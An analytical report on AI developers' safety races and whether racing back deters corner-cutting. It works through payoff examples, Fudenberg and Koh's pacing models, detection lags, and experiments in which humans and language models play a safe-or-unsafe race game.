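# Punishing an AI developer that cuts corners on safety when racing back harms everyone

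## What a punishment has to achieve

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and releasing a model early helps with all three. They also test models for dangerous behaviour, secure them against attack and misuse, and sometimes delay a release until they have the test results, all of which slows them down. A company that drops this work can get ahead of one that keeps it up. The easiest response for a rival is to drop the work too, which raises the danger for both companies and everyone else. The question is which penalties other than racing back could make cutting corners not worthwhile, and who could impose them.

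Restraint means developing at the pace and with the safeguards that developers have agreed on or come to expect of each other. At the end of November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the large early stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Cutting corners, or skimping, means going faster or saving money by dropping safety work that restraint would require.

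Restraint has little legal backing so far. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, but Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) still reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace.

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each expect the other to finish a round of safety testing before releasing a model, and A releases without it. A need not be reckless to do this. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a hypothetical company with an image-recognition model that performs very well but that its engineers have not yet properly evaluated in the real world. The managers fear that a competitor will reach the market first, so they release the model and gamble that their limited in-house testing is enough. B, meanwhile, has lost time by doing its testing.

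### Why skimping pays in a single round

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early account of this situation as a problem between firms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They called it a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so companies can cooperate and still compete over everything else.

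When one company speeds up by spending less on safety, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut their own safety spending to regain their places. If they all do, they end up in roughly the order they started in, with riskier systems. The public loses too, much as it does with pollution. A price war is also a collective action problem for the firms in it, but their customers gain from the low prices.

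Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive enough to keep companies in older industries, such as drug makers, from racing each other to the bottom. They expected these forces to be weaker for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is and because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may be false. If it is false, developers have less to gain from speed, and so less to gain from cutting corners on safety.

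The following example uses invented numbers to show the incentives. Outsiders are people who bear the risk of unsafe development but are neither offender nor punisher.

| In one round | Payoff to the developers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 0 |
| One skimps alone | 5 for the one that skimps, 0 for the other | 4 |
| Both skimp | 1 each | 10 |

If developer B shows restraint, developer A gets 5 by skimping on safety and 3 by showing restraint. If B skimps, A gets 1 by skimping and 0 by showing restraint. A does better by skimping in both cases, and so does B by the same reasoning, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Neither developer's payoff includes the harm to outsiders, so that harm gives them no incentive to show restraint.

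More trust would not solve this. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A, and skimping is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Skimping is worth more for every *p*, so A does better by skimping even if it is certain that B will show restraint. Askell and colleagues list trust as only one of five factors that favour cooperation. The other four concern payoffs: a high value for mutual cooperation, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting someone else's cooperation, and a large loss when everybody defects. Punishment works mainly on the gain from exploiting others, so it has to lower the 5 that A gets by skimping while B shows restraint.

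### What repeated dealings change

Developers compete repeatedly. There will be another model next year, probably sooner, and B can make its conduct then depend on A's conduct now. The bluntest way is a grim trigger, in which B shows restraint until A's first breach and races forever after. Whether this deters A depends on A's discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that A gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's.

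If A restrains for ever it gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If A skimps now it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore δ ≥ 1/2.

If A skimps, it gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round. At a discount factor of 1/2, all the later rounds together count as much as the current one, so the gain and loss balance. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for skimping alone were 7 instead of 5, A would need a discount factor of at least 2/3.

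The discount factor has to reflect both impatience and the chance that there will be no meaningful later round. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development may come to resemble a game played once, where the prospect of retaliation has little effect. That possibility has become less remote. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A developer that expects one leap to decide the race will give little weight to what its rivals might do to it afterwards.

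The race may instead have no finish line. Askell and colleagues considered a perpetual race, in which firms struggle to stay ahead of each other and later rounds still matter. It isn't clear which kind of race better describes AI development, and the answer matters for any punishment that comes after the offence.

### Why racing back is the default

Racing back means responding to a rival's corner-cutting by speeding up and cutting corners too. It is the threat in a grim trigger strategy, and it comes to mind first because B controls when its own training runs start, how much testing they get and when the product ships, but has no such control over A. Formal models often build in this limit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, lets each firm choose only its own development speed.

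Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow their own models at any time, but their proposals for slowing down depend on others joining in. Of the three steps in Amodei's September plan, Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, which is to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The other two need coordination across the industry or between governments, and Amodei called some of the useful forms of coordination "legally challenging".

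Antitrust law is part of the difficulty. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company that pauses on its own raises little concern under Section 1, the US antitrust rule against anticompetitive agreements, because it has made no agreement. By the same logic, a company that speeds up on its own hasn't made one either. Joint action is riskier, and Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from collaborating on safety even when doing so is demonstrably beneficial.

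Racing back also leaves B better off. In the table, B gets 0 if it keeps restraining itself while A skimps, and 1 if it races. B needs no ally to race, and no proof that would satisfy a third party. Racing back doesn't have to look like punishment either, since outsiders would find it hard to tell apart from ordinary competition or fear of falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. A developer with such worries has a motive to speed up whether or not it wants to punish anyone.

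B has some indirect influence over A. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, so it deserves some caution. Askell and colleagues list criticism, economic and legal incentives, and early access to new computing power among the ways to encourage good conduct. But most of these methods need someone besides B to act, such as a journalist, an engineer with another job offer, a regulator or a chip supplier, whereas B can race back on its own.

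### Five tests

A good punishment should outweigh the gain from cheating, be something the punisher would actually carry out, harm the developer that cheated but not outsiders, and be possible to end. Being easy to use is a weak reason to choose a punishment. Racing back meets some of these criteria well and others badly.

In the example, a developer that skimps alone gains 2 over restraint, so the penalty it expects must exceed 2 to deter it. If A thinks it has an even chance of escaping notice, the penalty itself must exceed 4. A sufficient penalty also lets A's trust in B affect its choice. Without a penalty, A does better by skimping, however likely it thinks B is to show restraint. Suppose instead that any developer that skimps alone is certain to incur a penalty of 3, and that there is no penalty when both skimp. The lone skimper's payoff falls from 5 to 2, and restraint becomes A's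 better choice whenever A puts the chance of B's restraint above one half.

Some experience from other industries suggests that sanctions matter. After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation scheme, and suggest this may be because the nuclear body is linked to a government regulator with meaningful sanctions. This is only one comparison, and the two industries differ in many other ways.

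Even a large penalty won't deter anyone who doesn't believe it will be carried out. A threat is credible if carrying it out would still be worthwhile for the party that made it after the offence has happened. B's threat to race is credible on the numbers above, since racing brings B 1 and holding back brings 0. But that 1 has to include B's own share of the danger. If the risk of disaster when both developers cut corners were great enough to push the figure below 0, B would do better to hold back after A's breach, and A could predict this and ignore the threat. Milder punishments must also be credible. For example, a company that threatens to cut off a lucrative partner may prefer to keep the income once the offence has happened.

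Racing back does the most harm to outsiders. A's breach exposes them to a harm of 4, and B's retaliation raises it to 10. If a unit of harm counts the same as a unit of payoff, the round is worth 6 when both restrain, 1 when A skimps alone and −8 when B joins in, so B's response accounts for 9 of the 14 points lost. A threat that works never has to be carried out, but no threat works every time, and when this one fails, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in making it.

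A punishment should also fall mainly on the offender. The example treats a breach as clear-cut, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies invest in safety by degrees, that they may fall short without intending to, and that a vague agreement may not settle what counts as breaking it. B could therefore punish a rival that has done nothing wrong. Even when B has the right culprit, racing back also harms a third developer that kept up its safety work, because that developer faces the faster rival and the added danger along with A. A targeted penalty is one that mainly harms the offender and doesn't require anyone else to skimp on safety.

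Finally, a punishment should be able to stop, which the grim trigger never does. After one breach or false alarm, both developers get 1 instead of 3 in every later round, and outsiders suffer a harm of 10 each time. OpenAI warned in its 2019 post of "negative spirals", in which one party loses trust and stops cooperating and the others follow. Askell and colleagues, citing the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, see some forgiveness as strategically useful because it can keep a mistake or misreading from starting such a spiral and can pull the parties out of one. A punishment also needs some route back to good standing, because an offender that will be treated the same whatever it does next has no reason to resume its safety work.

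## Testing whether a threat to race back would work

In the one-round example, B's threat to race back is credible because B gets 1 by racing back and 0 by holding back. If the shared danger lowered the payoff to −1 when both skimp, B would hold back, and A could keep getting 5 every round.

The result changes if A creates all of the danger by skimping alone. Suppose each developer loses 2 from the danger as soon as either one skimps, whether or not the other joins in. A then gets 3 by skimping alone, no more than it gets from restraint. If A skimps, B gets −2 by holding back and −1 by racing, so B would carry out its threat to race. Mutual skimping gives each developer −1, as in the earlier version, but A now has no reason to provoke B.

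Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a related result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper on the race to build AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to UChicago Harris (2026), firms in their model may keep racing even when they expect the prize to have negative value, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

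A test of the threat therefore needs to cover how large the danger is and how much of it the punisher would add. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) gives a precise answer on the size of the danger but makes a strong assumption about the punisher's share.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can restart at any time, which makes retaliation possible.

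Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It represents how much capability safety research or public institutions can cope with at the time, and neither firm can make it rise faster. The risk depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. A constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time, since 1 − e^(−0.9) is about 0.59. The hazard may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

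Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where α > β > 0. α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains a tenth of a unit of capability raises its own profit by about 22% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both firms gain a tenth, each firm's profit rises by about 11%. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

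Racing means moving at full speed at all times. Under pacing, which represents restraint in the model, two firms that are level with each other at the threshold both advance at speed *g* and so take no risk.

### Why the threat works only within a band

Fudenberg and Koh first reduce the hazard to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it. They then compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

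The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β). Profits grow at the rate α − β when both firms race and at *g*(α − β) when both pace. The cutoff is the difference between these rates, which is the growth the firms give up by pacing together. If the hazard is below the cutoff, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, so A would welcome the race that B threatens. A firm that races forever earns at least the value of mutual racing whatever its rival does, so no response from B can make A's breach unprofitable.

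The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the growth that one firm gives up by pacing while its rival's course stays the same. Below it, racing is the best response to a rival that always races, so the threat is credible. Above it, a firm with a lead would gain by slowing to the threshold for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so the firms can no longer count on a race that lasts for ever.

The threat works between the cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a wider class of profit functions too, provided that the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)α, where α is now the least that one unit of a firm's own progress adds to the logarithm of its profit. Permanent pacing is then an equilibrium (neither firm gains by departing from it alone) if and only if each firm values it at least as much as mutual racing, and a grim trigger is enough to sustain it. The ceiling on the hazard keeps the punishment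 credible. If a firm holds itself one unit of capability below what it would reach at full speed, it loses at least α in the logarithm of its profit. The accumulated hazard it avoids is at most the ceiling divided by 1 − *g*, which equals α, so it doesn't gain by slowing down against a rival that is racing.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table below is this report's own calculation from the paper's formulas, with *r* = 3 and a constant hazard. A value of 0.400 means that the firm's whole future is worth 0.4 time units of profit at today's rate.

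| Hazard | Both pace | One races, rival never answers | Both race | Longest detection lag that sustains pacing | Chance of disaster in one time unit of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | none | 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 59% |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | any | 70% |

At a hazard of 0.3, firms do better when both race than when both pace, so the threat to race back is too weak. At 0.6 and 0.9, a firm would gain by racing if its rival never raced back, but it loses once the rival does. These are the cases in which the threat has some deterrent effect.

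At 1.2, a firm that races gets 0.370 instead of 0.400, even if its rival never races back. The threat to race forever is also no longer credible, because a firm with a lead could stay at the threshold instead. If the lead never ran out, staying there would get it 0.333, compared with 0.313 for continuing to race. Firms in the model still pace without the threat, because the prospect of disaster is enough to deter each of them from racing.

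In the band, restraint is possible but far from guaranteed, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium and a firm can't escape it by slowing down unilaterally. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm that starts on the threshold, a tenth of a unit ahead of a rival that always races. If the firm slows until the rival catches up and then races again, its payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start.

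When the hazard is constant, the cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate, so they convert easily into annual risks. Suppose a year of racing would raise both firms' profits 20% more than a year of pacing would. Mutual racing is then a deterrent only if the firms put the chance of disaster at one in six a year or more, because at a lower risk the expected loss is smaller than the gain from extra growth. If α is twice β, as in the example, the band runs from about 17% to about 31% a year. The prospect of a race would not deter a firm that put the risk at 1% a year.

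Progress on safety lowers the whole band. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would mean giving up less growth, and the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.9 would then deter both firms without any threat.

### What the threat costs when it fails

At a constant hazard of 0.9, near the top of the band, each firm's value is 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400, if both pace and 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345, if both race. Carrying out the threat therefore lowers each firm's value by about 14%.

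Outsiders face a 59% chance of disaster within one time unit of racing and about 83% within two. The race never ends, so disaster eventually happens. The firms lose much less because racing also raises their profits. Without any danger, a race would be worth 0.500 to each firm, including 0.100 from faster growth. The danger takes away 0.155. Outsiders bear the same danger but, in the model, get none of the extra profit. The firms in this example also discount the future heavily, so a disaster two time units away matters little to them.

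The effective hazard measures only what the firms lose, so two races that deter the firms equally can carry quite different risks for the public. In the paper's illustration with these parameters, the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh chose its slope to make the effective hazard 0.9, so the firms again compare 0.400 with 0.345. Yet the chance of disaster within one time unit of racing is about 80%, compared with 59% under a constant hazard of 0.9. Over the first quarter of a unit, the chance is lower, about 10% compared with 20%.

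It is less clear how much of this danger B is responsible for. In the one-round example, B's retaliation raised the harm to outsiders from 4 to 10. In the model, however, only the firm in front creates danger, so if A has pulled ahead and would keep racing whatever B did, B adds no risk by racing behind it. That assumption is reasonable for a danger that comes from the most capable system in existence, such as a loss of control over it, but it fits poorly where each careless developer adds its own chance of a theft, an accident or a misused product. There, B's retaliation does additional harm, and B has more reason to hold back from retaliating.

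Even under the model's assumption, retaliation has a downside if A might have turned back. Fudenberg and Koh describe a milder way to sustain pacing, which works above the same lower cutoff. When one firm gets ahead, the other races until it catches up. The leader waits, provided the threshold is not too far behind, and then both pace again. Under this rule, B speeds up only to close the gap, whereas a grim trigger keeps both firms racing for good.

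However, the firms have only a short time to turn back. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9 and A's breach sets off a race in which the two firms stay level. After about 0.12 time units, they are so far above the threshold that each would rather keep racing than wait through a risky pause while safety catches up. That time is this report's own calculation from the paper's values for racing and waiting. Beyond that point, even stopping together would leave both firms worse off, so they have no reason to renegotiate, although outsiders would still gain if they stopped.

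### How soon a breach must come to light

So far, B has seen every move immediately. In practice, others can see a breach only after a delay, called the detection lag. Fudenberg and Koh model it as a fixed delay *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and creates no danger.

Suppose A starts to race in secret. Its first overly advanced model comes out after a time *L*, and B notices only then and starts racing too. B's faster work takes another *L* to reach the market, and A's products pull further ahead in the meantime. The gap stops growing once B's faster models arrive, but A keeps a permanent lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

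Measured from the release of A's first overly advanced model, the value of this breach at a hazard of 0.9 is

B(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−2.4s) ds + e^(0.5L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−2.9s) ds

B(*L*) = 0.417 − 0.072 e^(−2.4L).

The first integral covers the period in which B's products still advance at the pacing speed. In the second, both firms' products advance at full speed and A has its lasting lead. With no lag, the breach is worth 0.345, the value of mutual racing. As the lag grows, the breach's value approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Pacing is worth 0.400, so the longest lag that sustains pacing satisfies e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives *L* ≈ 0.61. This is also this report's own calculation from the paper's formula.

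A time unit has no fixed length in months or years, but the limit can be expressed in profits. After 0.61 time units, A's profits are about 84% higher than they would have been under pacing. If A's profits could rise further than that before B's response reached the market, the threat would no longer deter A.

The limit on the lag is much tighter at lower hazards in the band. At a hazard of 0.6, the threat fails once the lag exceeds 0.09 time units, because racing unanswered is far more attractive there. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing holds in the model whatever the lag, since A would not want to race even in secret. Anything that reveals internal progress sooner, such as evaluators embedded in the company, makes the threat work in more cases.

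A lag short enough to deter a breach may still be far too long to allow a recovery after one. If A breached anyway and B's response took 0.61 time units to arrive, the frontier would already be 0.30 units above the threshold, about five times the distance at which two level firms would lose interest in stopping. The model also treats hidden systems as harmless until deployment. If a system can do damage while a company uses it internally, outsiders are at risk before B knows there is anything to punish.

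The lag also weakens the finding that the threat isn't needed at high hazards. When development is hidden, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every hazard, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, because slowing down doesn't reduce the danger when a rival is level and certain to race. The finding means only that restraint can hold without the threat once both firms expect it.

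### Who has to believe in the danger

The firms in the model count a disaster only as an end to their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted losses to society. In the example, a small concern for those losses would be enough to change the firms' choice. At a hazard of 0.3 both prefer to race, but each would prefer to pace if it counted a disaster as an extra loss worth more than about 0.27 time units of its profit at that moment.

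When both firms take the harm to outsiders seriously, they need the threat less. But if only B, the punisher, takes it seriously, and B's racing would add to the danger, B is reluctant to retaliate. Its threat is then not credible, even though A still has to be deterred.

Disagreement about the hazard has similar effects. The model assumes that both firms know the hazard, so it doesn't cover this case, but the table gives some idea of what would happen if A believed the hazard was 0.3 and B believed it was 1.2. A would race no matter what B threatened. Once A was ahead, B would race too, because doing so would raise B's profits without changing the danger A had created. Both firms would then be racing, even though B thinks the race is ruinous for both.

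If A instead put the hazard at 0.6 and expected B to race back, it would be deterred, because it would expect 0.385 from a mutual race and 0.400 from pacing. But if B's racing added danger of its own, B's belief in a hazard of 1.2 could keep it from retaliating. A would then expect 0.476 from racing alone and go ahead. So a high hazard makes the threat unnecessary only if the firm tempted to cheat believes in it. The punisher's belief in it doesn't help and may make the punisher unwilling to retaliate.

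A shared concern for profits doesn't guarantee safe cooperation either. For certain values in the band, when the firms are patient enough, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that pays both firms more than pacing. The firms take turns racing, and the threat of an endless race enforces the arrangement. If they start at the threshold, the first firm to race immediately crosses it, which makes disaster possible. The same punishment that supports restraint can therefore also support a profitable agreement to risk other people's safety.

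### When nobody can threaten to resume

In July 2026, two months before their model of pacing, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can never restart once they stop (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026). No firm can threaten to resume racing, so the paper shows how the risk of disaster alone affects the firms' choices. That risk comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when the last firm stops, and the firms keep earning from what they have built.

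A firm that continues for another moment raises its future profits but risks losing all of them. Early on, the gain outweighs the risk. As the hazard rises relative to the gain, the firms eventually reach a point where either would stop even if it were the only one left. If both are still going at that point and one stops, the other sees it and stops too. Each firm knows this, so with perfect observation neither goes further, and the race ends without any punishment.

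The danger of disaster may eventually be enough to end a race without a threat, but the race ends late. With the profit function used above and α = 2 and β = 1, each firm continues until the hazard reaches 2, because it compares the danger with its own gain of α. The two firms together would do best to stop at a hazard of 1, where the danger equals their joint gain of α − β. These figures are again this report's own arithmetic, and they don't count the interests of outsiders, who would presumably want the firms to stop even earlier. Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms could resume, the threat to do so could support an earlier and more efficient stop. It could also keep a race going past the point at which it would otherwise end.

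Delay causes more trouble here, because a firm gains from stopping only if its rival finds out and stops too. In an example where the hazard is ten times the discount rate, an endless race becomes an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 time units on average to arrive, though equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. If the news arrives quickly enough, the firms overshoot the stopping point only by a time comparable to the delay.

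Fudenberg and Koh also add a chance that the rival never stops. They treat such a rival as irrational, but a developer that doesn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. With the same numbers and news that takes two time units to arrive on average, their formulas imply that every equilibrium is an endless race if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop at once or never stop. Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to hold out. At 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

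These thresholds are low because of the payoffs chosen for this example. A safe joint stop is worth 10 and an endless race about 1.2, so stopping is worth the risk even if there is only a small chance that the other firm will stop too. If the gap between these payoffs were smaller, each firm would need more confidence that the other would stop.

Faster news can even do harm when trust is low. Two firms that had planned to stop together may each prefer to wait and check that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what they lose by waiting. If the chance that the rival is rational is about 8%, the firms no longer stop together once the average delay in news falls below roughly 2.3 time units. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56.

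The prospect of disaster is least likely to deter firms by itself when stopping doesn't end the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that stays at its highest level after everyone has stopped. A firm then considers only the risk that further progress would add. A severe risk that is no longer growing gives the firm no reason to stop, and a uniformly higher risk makes the race longer because the firms have less left to lose.

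The model with a moving threshold has a milder version of this problem. At a hazard of 1.2, the prospect of disaster deters two level firms from racing if they start at the threshold. If they start more than about 0.09 units above it, they race on, because waiting for safety to catch up would be too risky. Neither paper measures where today's AI developers stand, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so precisely.

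### More than two developers

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two firms. If its formulas are extended to three, with each rival cutting into a firm's profits by the same β, the threat to race back gets stronger in theory. With α = 2 and β = 1, a race among all three would bring no growth in profits, so the lower cutoff falls to zero. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing would be worth 0.333 to each firm and a three-way race 0.303. But the threat works here only if both rivals race back. If only one did, the offender would get 0.357, more than it would get from pacing. This extension assumes that a third firm would cut into profits this much, which may not hold in a real market.

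Fudenberg and Koh find that when stopping is permanent and perfectly observed, the argument extends to any number of firms, as long as every firm knows the danger and knows that the others know it. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and then face the same choice with one fewer competitor, until the last firm prefers to stop too.

This requirement is harder to meet in a larger group. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of thinking the hazard too low to matter. The chance that at least one thinks so is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. One such developer is enough to start a race if it can take the lead.

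Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that more firms make things worse, but for a different reason. UChicago Harris reports that in their model, as more firms enter, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. But a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

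## What happens when developers answer corner-cutting in kind

In the models so far, firms calculate what they would gain or lose by racing back. People may also race back out of anger or fear of losing. Two experiments recorded how players responded to a rival's unsafe moves, and OpenAI has published the conditions under which it would lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

### People playing a race for money

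In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A Safe move took a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

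Players also received a small payoff each round. They got 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

Playing Unsafe was risky only for a player who finished first or tied. That player could lose everything earned in the race, with a probability equal to the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) times the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Unsafe moves put nobody else at risk, so the experiment doesn't model the harm an AI race could do to outsiders.

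Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

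Fernández Domingos and Han also analyzed how players responded to each other, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They had not planned this analysis in advance. Players who had just played Safe were more likely to play Unsafe next if their rival had just played Unsafe, which is the most relevant result for retaliation. The coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would go up to about 65%.

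The preregistered statistical model gave a weaker result. Its coefficient of 0.282, an odds ratio of about 1.3, fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). This model accounts for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe, so part of the larger estimate may come from pairs in which both players liked to take risks, rather than from one player's response to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the coefficients as causal, because every move depends on the whole history of the game.

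The evidence on falling behind is more fragile than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of an Unsafe move by about 26%. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the model. Adding up the coefficients also shows that the pattern depends on the previous moves. Among players who had just played Safe against an Unsafe rival, being further behind made little difference. Among those who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

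### Punishment or catching up

A player who answers Unsafe with Unsafe may want to punish the rival, but the move also serves the player's own interest. If the rival keeps playing Unsafe, also playing Unsafe raises the player's own payoff from 0.6 to 2 and preserves the chance of winning the prize. It lowers the rival's payoff by only 0.4, from 2.4 to 2. A player who wants to punish and one who only wants to catch up would both play Unsafe, so we can't tell their motives apart from their moves alone. Participants later answered a survey question about whether their opponent's choices had affected their own, but the public dataset doesn't include the answers.

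A different experiment could separate the wish to punish from the wish to catch up by letting players pay a small sum to reduce a rival's earnings without changing anyone's place in the race. Players who only wanted to catch up would have no reason to pay.

Racing back can look like ordinary competition, which weakens it as a signal. The threat deters developer A only if A believes developer B will hold back as long as A does. If A thinks B would have raced anyway, it has no reason to regret its breach or to behave differently next time.

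A weak response doesn't deter A much, even when A understands it. Using the payoffs from the one-round example, suppose B skimps half the time after A shows restraint and 65% of the time after A skimps, which is about the change the larger estimate implies. By skimping now, A gains 2 if B shows restraint this round and 1 if B skimps, or 1.5 on average. If A returns to restraint in the next round, the higher chance that B skimps lowers A's average payoff by 3 × 0.15, or 0.45. B's response would have to be much stronger, or last much longer, for A to lose overall by skimping.

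Copying a rival's moves does little to reduce the earnings of a player who always plays Unsafe. With the experiment's payoffs and an average of nine rounds, that player earns 121.6 against a rival who always plays Safe and 118.4 against one who starts with Safe and then copies, before allowing for the risk of losing everything. The copier never recovers the half step lost in the first round, so the Unsafe player still wins the prize. Two players who always play Safe earn 59 each.

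| Maximum risk | Always Unsafe, rival never responds | Always Unsafe, rival copies | Both always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 107 | 59 |
| 60% | 49 | 47 | 59 |
| 90% | 12 | 12 | 59 |

In the 10% group, a developer benefits from always playing Unsafe despite the copying. In the 60% and 90% groups, it wouldn't benefit even without the copying, so the deterrent is its own risk.

Copying is more useful against a single Unsafe move. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step, at little risk. A rival who copies makes up the half step in the next round. Even so, when Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies, starting with Safe and then copying was an equilibrium only at a maximum risk of 90%. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies started with an Unsafe move.

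### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared seven models with the human players. They also trained a statistical predictor for each group, using five facts known before each move: the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the risk level and the round number. The last column below gives the share of the predictor's output that came from the rival's last move.

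| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano and the human players chose Unsafe about equally often, but the rival's last move was much more important for predicting the humans' choices than the model's. How often a player chooses Unsafe therefore doesn't show how it responds to a rival's restraint or corner-cutting.

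For humans, the rival's last move contributed most to the prediction, but the predictor was right only 54% of the time on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The weight for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because that model played Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent did the same, so the opponent's last move mostly reflected the risk level.

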